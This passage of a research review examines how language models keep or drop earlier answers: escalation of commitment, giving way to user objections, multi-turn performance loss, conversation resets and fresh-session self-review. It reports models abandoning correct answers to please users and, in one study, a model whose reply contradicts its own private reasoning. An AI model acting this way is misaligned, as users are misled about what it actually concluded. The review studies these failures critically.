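Escalation did appear when two o4-mini agents discussed the second investment over three rounds of messages. All 500 trials followed a bad outcome. Agents described as peers escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one agent decided and the other only advised.

These figures need replication before anyone relies on them. The paper reports that peers gave one division an average share of 0.992 and the other pairs gave it 0.462, the same numbers it reports as escalation rates. It then gives an overall average of 0.487, but the two groups are almost equal in size, so the average should be about 0.73. Even if the escalation rates are right, the agents may be deferring to each other, which is different from being committed to an earlier answer.

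In the last study, o4-mini divided $50 million between a declining division and a rising one, and gave the declining one 68.95% on average. But the prompt supplied the commitment. It cast the model as an executive who had championed the declining division for over two decades, had stock options tied to it, was getting divorced and had a child's college fees to pay. The model made a single decision and had not argued for any position beforehand.

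An executive in that position has selfish reasons to keep the division alive, so a model could favour it just by playing the part well. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split rather than with a version of the prompt that left out the pressures, so the study can't show which of them mattered. The result is a reason to be careful about telling a model that it has always believed in a plan, but it provides little evidence about plans that a model and a user develop together over twenty turns.

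### Objections from users

Users can often get a model to drop an answer just by objecting to it. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, asked two models almost 3,000 multiple-choice maths questions and then repeated a short challenge nine times. When the challenge was "You are wrong", GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell from 31.5% to 19.1% at its lowest point, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's fell from 41.0% to 29.1%. "Are you sure?" lowered each model's accuracy by about five points.

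A fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show deference, because random changes would also lower a good score. Suppose that on each turn a right answer becomes wrong with probability p and a wrong answer becomes right with probability r. He and colleagues show that accuracy then settles at

long-run accuracy = r / (p + r)

If p is 10% and r is 5%, accuracy ends up at 33% wherever it started. On a set of very hard questions, repeated challenges raised GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy by about two points from a starting level of about 10%. The challenges still had an effect on the maths questions, because Gemini's accuracy moved by only 0.2 to 2.8 points in a control where the researchers repeated the question without a challenge.

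Larger models may correct more of their mistakes when challenged. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* reports that, in the two model families it covers, objections overturned a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones in the smallest models, but about equal shares of both in models with seven or eight billion parameters. Overturning equal shares still lowers a good model's accuracy, for the reason Tang and Lin give.

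Reasoning models vary widely in how often they drop a correct answer when challenged. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked nine of these models 700 factual questions and followed each correct answer with eight different objections in random order. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Correct first answers | Answers that became wrong at least once |
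|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 | 30 (5%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 33 (6%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 | 103 (16%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 260 (40%) |
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 347 (52%) |

Many of these changes were temporary. In 173 of its 347 cases, Claude gave wrong answers for at least two rounds and then returned to the right one. Suggesting a particular wrong answer was the first or second most effective objection for every model, while claiming to be an expert was generally the least effective.

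Huang and Zhang found that how readily a model yields to a user who states an alternative is almost unrelated to how readily it yields to one who only objects. They compared users who stated the opposite verdict on a moral story with users who only disputed the model's verdict, and subtracted how often the model changed its verdict without any objection. A fairly confident opposite opinion raised GPT-5-mini's rate of change by 38.1 percentage points, and a mild dispute raised it by 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the mild dispute had the larger effect, at 21.7 points compared with 13.1 for the opposite opinion. Neither changed Claude Opus 5's rate much, so yielding to users isn't inevitable.

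A model that often changes its answers may still show a commitment effect. In the latitude test, Gemma often gave up a visible answer when advice opposed it, but it gave up a hidden one more than twice as often. Neither He and colleagues nor Li and colleagues hid the first answer or attributed it to someone else. Their results therefore show that objections can outweigh any commitment effect, but don't rule one out.

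### Reasoning that holds while the answer changes

A model can change its answer without changing its reasoning. In one example from *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), Qwen3-32B correctly answered a question about where tonsillar tissue is found. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the model went through the options again in its private reasoning and reached the correct answer, C, but replied with D.

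The researchers ran the same 700 questions with the model's private reasoning turned on and off. Objections overturned right answers 12.0% of the time with reasoning on and 30.1% of the time with it off. When an answer first became wrong, the model's working still supported the right answer in 50.7% of 67 cases with reasoning on and 12.8% of 179 cases with it off.

They conclude that reasoning creates the mismatch, but the counts suggest that it mostly prevented another kind of failure. Cases in which the model changed its answer despite correct working rose only from about 23 to 34, while cases in which the working no longer supported the right answer fell from about 156 to 33. The first kind therefore made up a larger share of the remaining failures.

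The mismatch seems real. In 86 of 100 such cases, GPT-4o, acting as a second judge, agreed about what the reasoning had concluded, and in 13 it reached no clear verdict. The researchers also measured the model's preference among the options right after its reasoning, and it favored the correct one in 84% of these cases. But rewriting the replies to match the reasoning did more harm than good. The researchers attribute this to the user's wrong suggestion also appearing in the reasoning.

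The model gave up its first answer in its reply while still defending it in its reasoning, which matters for what counts as dropping a position. A user who sees only the reply would reasonably think the model had found a mistake. Huang and Zhang found a related difference on arithmetic problems, where one model worked the answer out again after an objection and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any working.

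### Asking the same question thirty times

Models can also move away from their earlier answers when no one objects. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (*B-score*, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) asked eight models the same question 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in one long conversation, where each model could see its earlier answers. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o chose 7 about 70% of the time in separate conversations but chose every digit about equally often in the long one.

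The B-score of an answer a is the difference between its frequencies in the two set-ups:

B(a) = P(a in separate conversations) − P(a in one conversation)

The score of a model's favourite answer averaged +0.41 on questions asking for a random choice and +0.27 on questions asking for an opinion. It would tend to be negative if a visible answer made a model more likely to repeat itself. The next table shows how often GPT-4o gave the answer it favoured in separate conversations.

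| Type of question | Example | Separate conversations | One conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Generate a random digit | 77% | 29% |
| Hard | Give the 50th decimal digit of pi | 68% | 39% |
| Opinion | Which digit do you prefer? | 89% | 68% |
| Easy | Which digit is the only even prime? | Nearly always correct | Almost unchanged |

Calling this a reduction in bias is fair for random choices, since a long run of sevens isn't random, but it is less convincing for hard questions. A model that guesses a wider range of digits when asked about pi no longer repeats the same wrong answer, but it isn't necessarily closer to the right one. Vo and colleagues suggest that models reconsider when they see their earlier answers. Repeating the question could also suggest to the model that its last answer was unsatisfactory.

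The effect on hard questions isn't universal either. Gemini 1.5 Flash's average B-score on them was only 0.03, which fits its stable accuracy when He and colleagues repeated questions without a challenge. With only nine hard questions, differences between models could easily be noise.

### Why commitment appears in some settings and not others

One obvious difference is that o4-mini, in the investment task, saw figures showing that its chosen division had declined, whereas the models that overrated their own patches saw no test results. But seeing bad results isn't enough by itself to make models change course. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave models records of failed searches or similar records of neutral searches. Eight of nine models changed strategy less often after the failed searches, seven of them by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points and a Qwen model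 by more.

The Qwen model changed strategy even less often (by 8 points) when the prompt described the failed searches as someone else's work, so this persistence doesn't look like commitment, at least in that model. Copying may explain some of it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small models that used software tools. When the context included a failed tool request and the resulting error, the models' next output repeated the request exactly in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure was in the context.

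How the decision is posed may therefore matter as much as the news. Barkett and colleagues asked for a split between two named divisions, so the alternative was already in the prompt, whereas a search agent has to think of a new strategy itself. If two of the three firms near the bicycle-repair business pull out, the owner might do better to ask the model to divide next year's budget between the second van and two other uses, instead of asking whether the van is still a good idea. Nobody appears to have tested this on a plan that a model helped write.

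Models change some of their answers because the user is displeased. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models endorsed a counterargument more often when a user raised it in a follow-up message than when they judged both answers side by side. Casual objections also swayed models more than formal critiques did, even when the casual ones gave no reasons. The side-by-side version removes both the dispute and the model's earlier turn. If models were strongly committed to their earlier answers, they should have endorsed the counterargument less often in the follow-up than in the side-by-side version.

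Models also drop correct answers when no user has expressed displeasure. *Who Flips?* presented models with anonymous arguments for wrong options, and they abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their correct answers. Extending the argument from one sentence to ten raised the average only from 48.4% to 50.2%. The models may have been responding more to the named alternative than to the argument for it, as in Tran's experiment. Some models could also have treated the prompt's statement that the reasoning "supports another choice as correct" as a correction.

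Models also drop a position more readily when they are less confident in it, but the size of this effect depends on how researchers measure confidence. Li and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities of the words in the answer. Objections overturned 9.3% of correct answers in the least confident third and 6.2% in the most confident third. This difference is small, but the confidence scores were bunched around 93%, so the groups differed little in confidence. Huang and Zhang asked each moral question 21 times and measured how often the verdict varied. A fairly confident opposite opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on questions where a model's verdicts were divided than on those where they were unanimous. Claude Sonnet 5's rate of change rose by 91.7 points on its ten most divided questions, compared with 25.5 points overall.

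Models sometimes changed unanimous verdicts too. Because these verdicts were so common, they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models most influenced by opinions. Uncertainty seems to make an objection more effective, but it may not be enough to change an answer without one. Gemma kept every visible answer in the latitude test when the adviser gave no opinion.

The remaining possibility is that models repeat themselves when the task rewards consistency. This fits the extremes of the B-score results, since random digits should vary while the answer to an easy question should stay the same. It also fits the investment task, where a model can move money after five bad years without implying that its original decision was foolish. However, a model that gives a low rating to a patch it has just submitted implies that the patch was bad, and it has no new information to justify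 the change.

But GPT-4o also became less consistent about its favourite digit, where a person would normally repeat the same answer. The account can also explain almost anything after the fact, because dropping an answer when a user complains can count as what a helpful assistant is expected to do. A fairer experiment would keep the patch in the turn where the model wrote it, add a failed test result, and ask for a rating, then ask for a rating of the same patch and result in a new conversation. If the failed test removed the gap between the two ratings, new evidence would be enough to stop a model from defending its own work. If the gap remained, the harsh treatment of failing divisions would probably be due more to how the investment task poses the choice than to the evidence of failure.

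## Long conversations and the removal of earlier replies

Users often add a requirement without objecting to the model's earlier answer, and the model then has to revise what it has already written. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks with the instruction either in one message or split across several. Splitting the instruction lowered scores by 39% on average. Researchers have since disagreed about how much of this loss comes from the models' own earlier replies, and some have tested this by deleting those replies.

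### One instruction over several messages

The 600 instructions came from existing tests of programming, database queries, software commands, school maths, table captions and document summaries. One maths problem asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the version with several messages, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds one fact at a time. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which fact to reveal next. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the facts ran out, so a model could make several attempts.

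To check whether splitting up an instruction made it harder to understand, the researchers also listed all the pieces in a single message. Models' scores were 95.1% as high as with the original wording. The number of pieces also mattered little. In a smaller test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already did worse when the instruction came in two parts. They did no worse at translating a document that arrived a few sentences at a time, probably because new sentences don't make the earlier translation wrong.

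Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times per model and divided the loss into two parts. Aptitude is the model's 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, or roughly how well it does on a good run. Unreliability is the gap between good and bad runs:

unreliability = 90th-percentile score − 10th-percentile score

Spreading out the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, which left a model's good and bad runs on the same task about 50 points apart. The researchers conclude that models mainly lose reliability, but their way of measuring aptitude favours that conclusion. On a pass-or-fail task, a model that succeeds in two of ten runs has a 90th-percentile score of 100 under the usual calculation, so it could drop from ten successes to two without losing any measured aptitude. Someone who asks only once would experience that drop as a large loss of ability.

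### Answering too early

In the snowball problem, a model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours. The right answer is five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour after melting. Laban and colleagues argue that models often answer too soon like this and then build on that answer.

On the programming and maths tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they first did so in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't control when a model answered, and the problems that models answer early may be harder.

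The length of the answers is better evidence that models build on their earlier attempts. On the four tasks with longer answers, final answers were 20% to 300% longer than when models received the whole instruction at once. Even the correct programs were 27% longer, which suggests that models kept patching an old draft when they should have started again. This could be an effect of the draft's content alone, since a model might patch a draft the user had pasted in just as readily.

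Models also underused some of the information the user had given them. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents in each message. In the eighth summary, 20% of the citations were to the newest documents and only 8% were to those from the second or third message. Some of the loss may therefore be unrelated to the model's replies.

### Restating the pieces

If models fail because the facts are scattered, repeating them together should help. The researchers tried this with two models on four of the tasks.

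| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per message, with the earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then all of them restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The most informative comparison is between the second and last rows. The final message contains every fact in both, but in the last row the model also reads the conversation that came before it. That earlier conversation lowered GPT-4o's score by 14 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 18, even though the user had restated everything. It contains both the model's replies and the user's scattered messages, so the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the drop.

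### Misread intent

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains the same drop differently. It argues that guessing early is reasonable for a model trained to be helpful, and that the problem starts when the model misreads the user's next message. If the model says three hours and the user replies only that some snowballs melt, the model may assume that the user accepted the first answer. The simulated users never told the model that a guess was wrong, though a real user might.

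The proposed remedy is a mediator, a model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request, which a separate assistant then answers. GPT-5.2 averaged about 91% when given the whole instructions at once, 48.5% when given one piece per message, and 72.6% with the mediator. DeepSeek-V3.2, a reasoning model, scored 94.7%, 60.8% and 81.9% in the same three conditions.

These results don't show that misread intent is the cause. The assistant receives only the rewritten request, so the mediator also removes all of the assistant's earlier replies. Under one rule that the researchers' system generated, the mediator is supposed to collect facts only from the user and ignore the AI's responses. A fairer test would add the rewritten request to the end of the old conversation. If the score stayed at 72.6%, unclear intent would be the better explanation. The restatement results above suggest that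 the score would fall.

Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models can't solve the problem because the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the user's intent. That is true early on, but by the last message the user has supplied every fact, and models do well when they read the same facts in a list. The two explanations are still compatible, because a premature answer may do more damage when the model takes the user's silence about it as approval.

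### Newer models

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, July 2026) reports a harder version of the test. Over seven messages, the user twice added a detail, twice changed one and twice switched to a related task. For three of the nine models, the table shows the percentage of tasks completed correctly, first with one full instruction and then with an instruction that changed over the conversation.

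| Model | School maths | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |

The smaller differences may be due to chance, since there were only 50 software tasks and 100 each for databases and search. The maths result is less likely to be due to chance, because all nine models lost 16 to 22 points on problems they could almost always solve in one message. GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to zero on software repair for a different reason. It used up its allowance of tool requests before finishing.

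These results show that current models still struggle with changing instructions. The results can't show whether the models are defending their own earlier replies, because when a user changes a detail, the old value remains in the user's earlier message as well as in those replies.

### Shifts in opinion

Long contexts can also move a model away from its original view. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their opinions before and after four activities. In debate, two models argued opposite sides of a moral or safety question. In persuasion, one model tried to change the other's mind over ten rounds. The other two activities were reading political texts of up to 80,000 words and researching political topics online.

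The researchers also tested behaviour by giving models a task in which the choice of action implied an opinion, such as booking a vegan restaurant. The table shows how often the stated opinion changed, with changes in behaviour in brackets.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% (40.6%) | 72.7% (43.3%) | 13.5% (10.1%) | 1.7% (9.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% (40.0%) | 27.2% (37.8%) | 18.4% (17.8%) | 10.6% (14.9%) |
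| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% (23.9%) | 37.8% (25.0%) | 12.2% (9.1%) | 10.1% (8.1%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% (17.8%) | 24.4% (19.4%) | 6.7% (15.6%) | 5.3% (10.8%) |

Grok 4's stated opinions changed the most after reading, at 27.2%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because models don't always answer a question the same way twice. But reading tended to move stated opinions towards the politics of the text, which chance wouldn't explain.

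In the debates, each model wrote half of the conversation, and GPT-5 still changed its answer more than half the time. Any commitment effect was evidently too weak to prevent this. The main results don't separate the influence of a model's own arguments from the influence of its opponent's, so they can't show whether a commitment effect existed.

The shift didn't depend on particular passages either. The researchers took a few texts that had strongly affected Grok 4 and removed the sentences most relevant to each question, up to 200 at a time. With the conservative texts, Grok 4's opinions still shifted in 83% to 90% of cases after the removal, compared with 90% before. If the same holds for business plans, deleting the paragraph in which the model argued for the second van might not be enough, because the rest of an enthusiastic conversation could still influence its verdict.

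### Deleting the model's replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of a model's earlier replies separately from that of the user's messages. They gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the tasks used by Laban and colleagues one piece at a time and recorded the conversations. They then replayed each conversation with the same user messages, but replaced every earlier model reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write a new final answer.

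The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset of 264 conversations, it rose by 0.069 when the researchers replaced earlier replies with a single word, and by 0.068 when they repeated the word to match the original reply's length. The benefit therefore came from removing what the replies said, not from shortening the context.

If the models' replies caused most of the loss, deleting them should have helped much more. But a small average gain can result from large effects in both directions, because some replies contain useful work and others contain mistakes. To check, the researchers took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than it did with the full instruction, and replaced one reply at a time. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of these conversations, while replacing 57.6% of the tested replies made no difference. The 63.7% figure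 probably overstates the harm, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation and had selected only conversations that went badly, so some would have improved by chance.

Some of the user's messages also become unclear when they are replayed without the model's replies. If a model asks whether the van should visit in the mornings and the user says "yes", deleting the question removes what the user agreed to.

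### Where deletion hurts

Real conversations contain more of these dependencies than the artificial ones, but also more changes of subject. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took 350 conversations between people and chatbots, each with five to ten exchanges. Four models answered the users' messages with different parts of the history removed, and GPT-5 judged whether each answer was better or worse than one written with the full history.

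| What remained of the history | Result compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| All user messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often better |
| Only the latest exchange | About as good in most models |
| All user messages, but none of the replies | Somewhat lower quality, though about as relevant |
| Nothing | Much worse |

Deleting the replies did so little harm partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages were self-contained requests, such as a new programming question. Another 30.5% gave specific feedback, such as asking for Python instead of Java, and a model could often follow these by starting again from the user's earlier messages. The remaining 33.1% referred to earlier turns without such detail, as in "Reflect on your response". Quality fell overall for two models, Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2, mainly on follow-up messages. Even on those messages, GPT-5.2's answers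 were better without the old replies about 30% of the time.

Most of the replies in these histories came from other chatbots, so the main experiment was off-policy. When the researchers used each model's own replies instead, deleting them often did no harm, and it helped two of the small models. Models may rely too much on their own text, but it is equally possible that the small models wrote worse replies than the original chatbots, so deleting them took away less that was useful.

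Huang and colleagues also looked for what they call context pollution, in which material from an old reply wrongly carries over into a new one. In one example, a user asked for code that grouped data with one method and later asked for a different method, but the model kept a setting from the first and introduced a bug. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge, they found pollution in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies and in 39.3% of conversations. The most common kind was continuing with an earlier approach after the user had asked for something else. Huang and colleagues cite Sinha and colleagues' study of long tasks as evidence that larger models are no less prone to relying on their earlier replies.

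When the researchers replaced the old replies with unrelated encyclopedia text of the same length, all 96 of the problems they retested disappeared. This rules out length as the cause but shows little else, because the encyclopedia text contains no setting for the model to copy. After reading this text, GPT-5.2 once apologised for its "earlier replies", which the researchers take as a sign that models may give special weight to text in their own turns. The model did identify the text as its own, but it also called the text garbage, so it gave it little, if any, special weight.

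Deletion removes the content and the authorship together, so none of these experiments isolates a commitment effect.

### Repairing one turn

Deleting all the earlier replies is wasteful if only one went wrong. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, October 2026) describes a way to find the faulty turn. Suppose a user looking for a flight says "not before 6 p.m." and the model records the opposite. Every flight it then considers is wrong, however carefully it handles the later requirements. When the user rejects its suggestion, the rejection shows that the model made a mistake but not where.

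The method keeps a list of everything the user might want and estimates the probability b(x) of each option x. It then scores each earlier interpretation by the total probability of the options it rules out:

cᵢ = Σₓ b(x) [1 − ℓᵢ(x)]

Here ℓᵢ(x) is 1 if the model's interpretation of turn i allows option x, and 0 if it rules x out. Suppose three flights remain possible after a rejection. The most likely, with probability 0.6, conflicts only with the model's interpretation of turn 2. Another, at 0.3, conflicts only with turn 4, and the last, at 0.1, conflicts with both. Turn 2 then scores 0.7 and turn 4 scores 0.4, so the interpretation of turn 2 is more likely to be wrong. The system deletes interpretations with high scores, asks the user to confirm those with middling scores, and keeps the rest.

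The researchers tested this on a guessing game like Twenty Questions, with the small model Llama 3.1 8B playing both sides. After a wrong guess, the system needed 8.1 further steps on average to reach the right answer. Checking every interpretation with the user, starting with the latest, took 20.2 steps, and restarting the game took 41.8. In a test based on hotel and restaurant bookings, restarting took only 3.2 steps, compared with 2.6 for selective repair, because one direct question could recover each lost fact. The number of steps a reset adds therefore depends on how hard it is to rebuild what the conversation had established.

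Morosini and colleagues also asked Llama to identify its own faulty interpretations. Their method needed 41.1% fewer steps than Llama's diagnosis, and it had a similar advantage over simple rules such as checking the latest turn first. Access to the conversation therefore gave Llama little or no advantage over those rules in finding its own mistakes. This result comes from one small model, and a larger one might do better.

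The method needs a complete list of what the user might want and assumes that the user's goal doesn't change. Neither is realistic for a business plan. The owner of the bicycle-repair business could still use the idea by going through the plan's assumptions and checking the doubtful ones, such as the guess that one employee in eight will use the service.

Developers could also train models to handle long conversations better. During training, *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) merges all of the user's messages into one request. It then rewards the model for giving answers in the long conversation that the original model would likely have given to the merged request. The method uses only examples where the merged request leads to better answers, so the model learns to match what it can already do in a single turn.

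### Four ways to reset a conversation

For now, users have to reset conversations themselves or rely on software that does it for them. When a conversation goes badly, Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to "consolidate everything I've told you so far", then starting a new chat and pasting in the result. The four main kinds of reset discard different information, and an earlier position can remain after any of them.

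| Reset | What it loses | How the earlier position can survive |
|---|---|---|
| A new chat with only the latest question | Everything else the user said | In the wording of the question |
| A new chat with the full request restated | Work already done and the reasons for rejecting other options | In requirements that began as the model's suggestions |
| The same chat without the model's replies | Whatever the user's answers referred to | In user messages that accept or build on the suggestions |
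| The same chat with the replies summarised | Details, calculations and caveats | In the summary, as a conclusion without its reasons |

The evidence for restating the request is strongest when the user knows all the requirements, since models did almost as well with a list of the pieces as with the original instruction. A jointly written plan is a harder case. In the bicycle-repair plan, deleting the model's turns would leave the user's enthusiasm for the employer fee. A model asked to list what the user had said would probably include the fee as a requirement, even though it was the model's idea.

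The evidence on summaries is mixed. They did best in the real conversations that Huang and colleagues studied, partly because models no longer repeated their old replies at length. But when Liu and colleagues tried a plain summary with GPT-4o-mini, it raised the average score only from 53.6% to 54.7% and lowered the score on database queries from 52.5% to 44.9%. A query depends on exact details that a summary can easily drop. Huang and colleagues also kept the user's messages in the context word for word, so their summaries didn't have to preserve those details.

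Neither study measured whether a summary makes a model more willing to reconsider, and there are good reasons to doubt it. A one-sentence summary of the paragraph on the second van would probably keep the model's recommendation to buy it but omit the reasons, which a reader would need to check the recommendation. Even an answer given without reasons can make a model less likely to switch, as it did in the latitude test and in Huang and Zhang's experiment. Huang and colleagues also put their summaries in the model's own turn, where the model would read them as its own earlier words.

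Having the same model write the summary adds another risk, because the model reads the whole conversation first. If the conversation has led it to treat the figure of one in eight as a fact, the summary may present it as one, and nothing in the fresh context will show that it was a guess. Llama was poor at finding its own misinterpretations, which suggests that we can't rely on a model to notice this.

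The owner can avoid some of these problems by writing the restatement personally. It should include the headcounts, the cost of the van and the fact that one firm has agreed to sign, but leave out the model's conclusion that the plan is sound. It should also include the one-in-eight figure, labeled as an unsupported estimate, because the model can't check the forecast without it.

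## Review by a fresh session of the same model

A user can ask a new session to check finished work instead of redoing it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a model finds more errors this way than in the conversation that produced the work. The paper's first version, from March 2026, concluded that it does, but a revision in October withdrew much of that conclusion.

### Thirty pieces of work and 150 planted errors

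Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Song then had it plant five errors in each piece: a wrong fact, an internal contradiction, something that would fail in real use, a passage readers could misunderstand, and an omission. For example, one planted error caused a program to count Saturdays as business days.

The same model reviewed every piece in four ways, three times each. A matching program compared the problems it reported with the planted errors by line number, keywords and error type. Precision is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review reports. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high:

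F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the revised averages.

| Where the model reviewed the work | What it could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and a first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| New session | The original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
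| New session | The work alone | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

Every method missed more than 70% of the planted errors. The differences between the methods are small by comparison.

### What the revision withdrew

The first version reported that a fresh session given only the work beat all three alternatives and came first in every run. But the fresh session came first only in run 1, the only run Song had tested for significance. Its F1 in that run was 37.2%, compared with 25.7% for a single review in the same session. In run 2, the single same-session review scored higher, with 28.6% against 25.0%.

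In run 3 of the same-session review, the model's own session had copied the results into files, and 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote those files. Song couldn't confirm that the descriptions came from genuine reviews and excluded the run, which had the lowest F1 of the three, at 19.4%. The fresh session's lead is statistically significant if the run is included (p = 0.043) but not if it is excluded (p = 0.26). A p-value of 0.26 means that a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about a quarter of the time if the two methods were equally good.

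The experiment doesn't establish that a fresh session beats a single self-review, but with only 30 pieces of work, it can't rule out a modest advantage either. The remaining same-model results are also hard to check, because the study has one author and no saved raw model output.

The matching program may also have missed errors that the fresh sessions reported correctly, because it looked for Korean keywords. The fresh sessions mostly answered in English and the original sessions in Korean. Song later improved the program's handling of Korean, which raised the F1 of the fresh-session reviews from about 29% to about 38% without any change in the reviews. That increase is larger than the spread between the four methods in the table, and the revision doesn't rescore those methods with the improved program.

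### A second look in the same session

One result held after the revision. The fresh session did better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). Song concludes that a second review is worthwhile only in a new session.

The instructions are another possible explanation. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a later paper that reuses these reviews, gives the planned prompts, but nobody recorded what the sessions actually received. The planned prompt for the second review included a warning that something may have been missed and an instruction to concentrate on parts the model had not pointed out before. A model that followed this instruction would leave out errors it had already found, and the score appears to count only the second list.

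Same-session review looks better when its first and second lists are combined. In run 1, the two lists together matched 53 of the 150 planted errors, or 35%. Pairs of fresh-session reviews matched between 30% and 43%, depending on which runs Song combined. The second same-session reviews still had the lowest precision, so checking them takes more work, but someone who keeps both lists may miss few additional real errors by staying in the same conversation.

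### More rounds of review

Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, used the same 30 pieces to test whether a fresh review should be followed by a second one. After a first review, the model wrote questions about the work, and a separate session answered them. The second reviewer saw the questions, the questions with their answers, or neither. Each score combines the findings from both rounds.

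| What the second reviewer saw | Planted errors found, out of 5 | False reports | Duplicates | Recall | F1 | F1 ignoring duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 53% | 37.6% | 41% |
| The work and the questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 59% | 29.3% | 35% |
| The work, questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 61% | 30.3% | 37% |
| The work alone | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 62% | 26.3% | 35% |

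A second round found more planted errors but added many more false reports, so one round had the best F1. Song also counts duplicate reports of a planted error against precision, which penalises any method that combines two lists. The last column excludes duplicates, using the averages in the table. One round still comes first, but its lead over a second review of the work alone shrinks from 11 points to about 6.

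The paper also cites the first study's unrevised figures. This undermines its claim that separating the sessions is "necessary and sufficient", which depends on those figures because none of the paper's own reviews took place in the original conversation. The comparison of one round with two isn't affected, because Song ran new reviews for every condition, nearly all of them in Korean.

Song attributes the false reports to pressure on a reviewer to find more errors after it has found the real ones. But the most false reports came when the second reviewer saw only the work, with no sign that anyone had reviewed it before. A simpler explanation is that each review produces about five false reports, so two produce about ten. There were also real errors left to find, since the first round missed nearly half of those planted.

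F1 also can't tell a user whether the extra errors are worth the trouble. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI weighs this for its own code reviewer. The expected value of a reported problem is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In the version with questions and answers, the second round found 0.37 more planted errors per piece and made 3.24 more false reports, so only about one new report in ten was real. Ignoring the last term, checking such a report is worthwhile only if avoiding a real error is worth more than ten times the effort of the check. In the first round, about one report in three was real, so the threshold is three times the effort. A second round would be wasteful for spelling mistakes in the bicycle-repair plan, but it might be worthwhile for an error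 in the cash-flow forecast.

Another way to use the same effort is to run separate reviews and keep only the findings they agree on. When Song did this with three fresh reviews, keeping findings that at least two reported, F1 rose only slightly, from 37.6% for one review to 39.3%, and the paper doesn't test that difference. Voting also discards any real error that only one review found.

### Are the false reports false?

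In both studies, a "false report" is any report that doesn't match a planted error. The model may also have made mistakes of its own when it wrote the work, and reporting one of those lowers the reviewer's measured precision.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) suggests that automatic scoring can greatly understate a reviewer's precision. Models checked answers for factual errors, and a flag counted as a false alarm if the answer had avoided one particular planted claim. People examined 25 of these apparent false alarms and found that none was genuine and that 22 had identified some other real error. However, Song checked 20 borderline reports by hand and judged all of them false. The true precision of the fresh reviews is therefore uncertain, though probably higher than the tables show.

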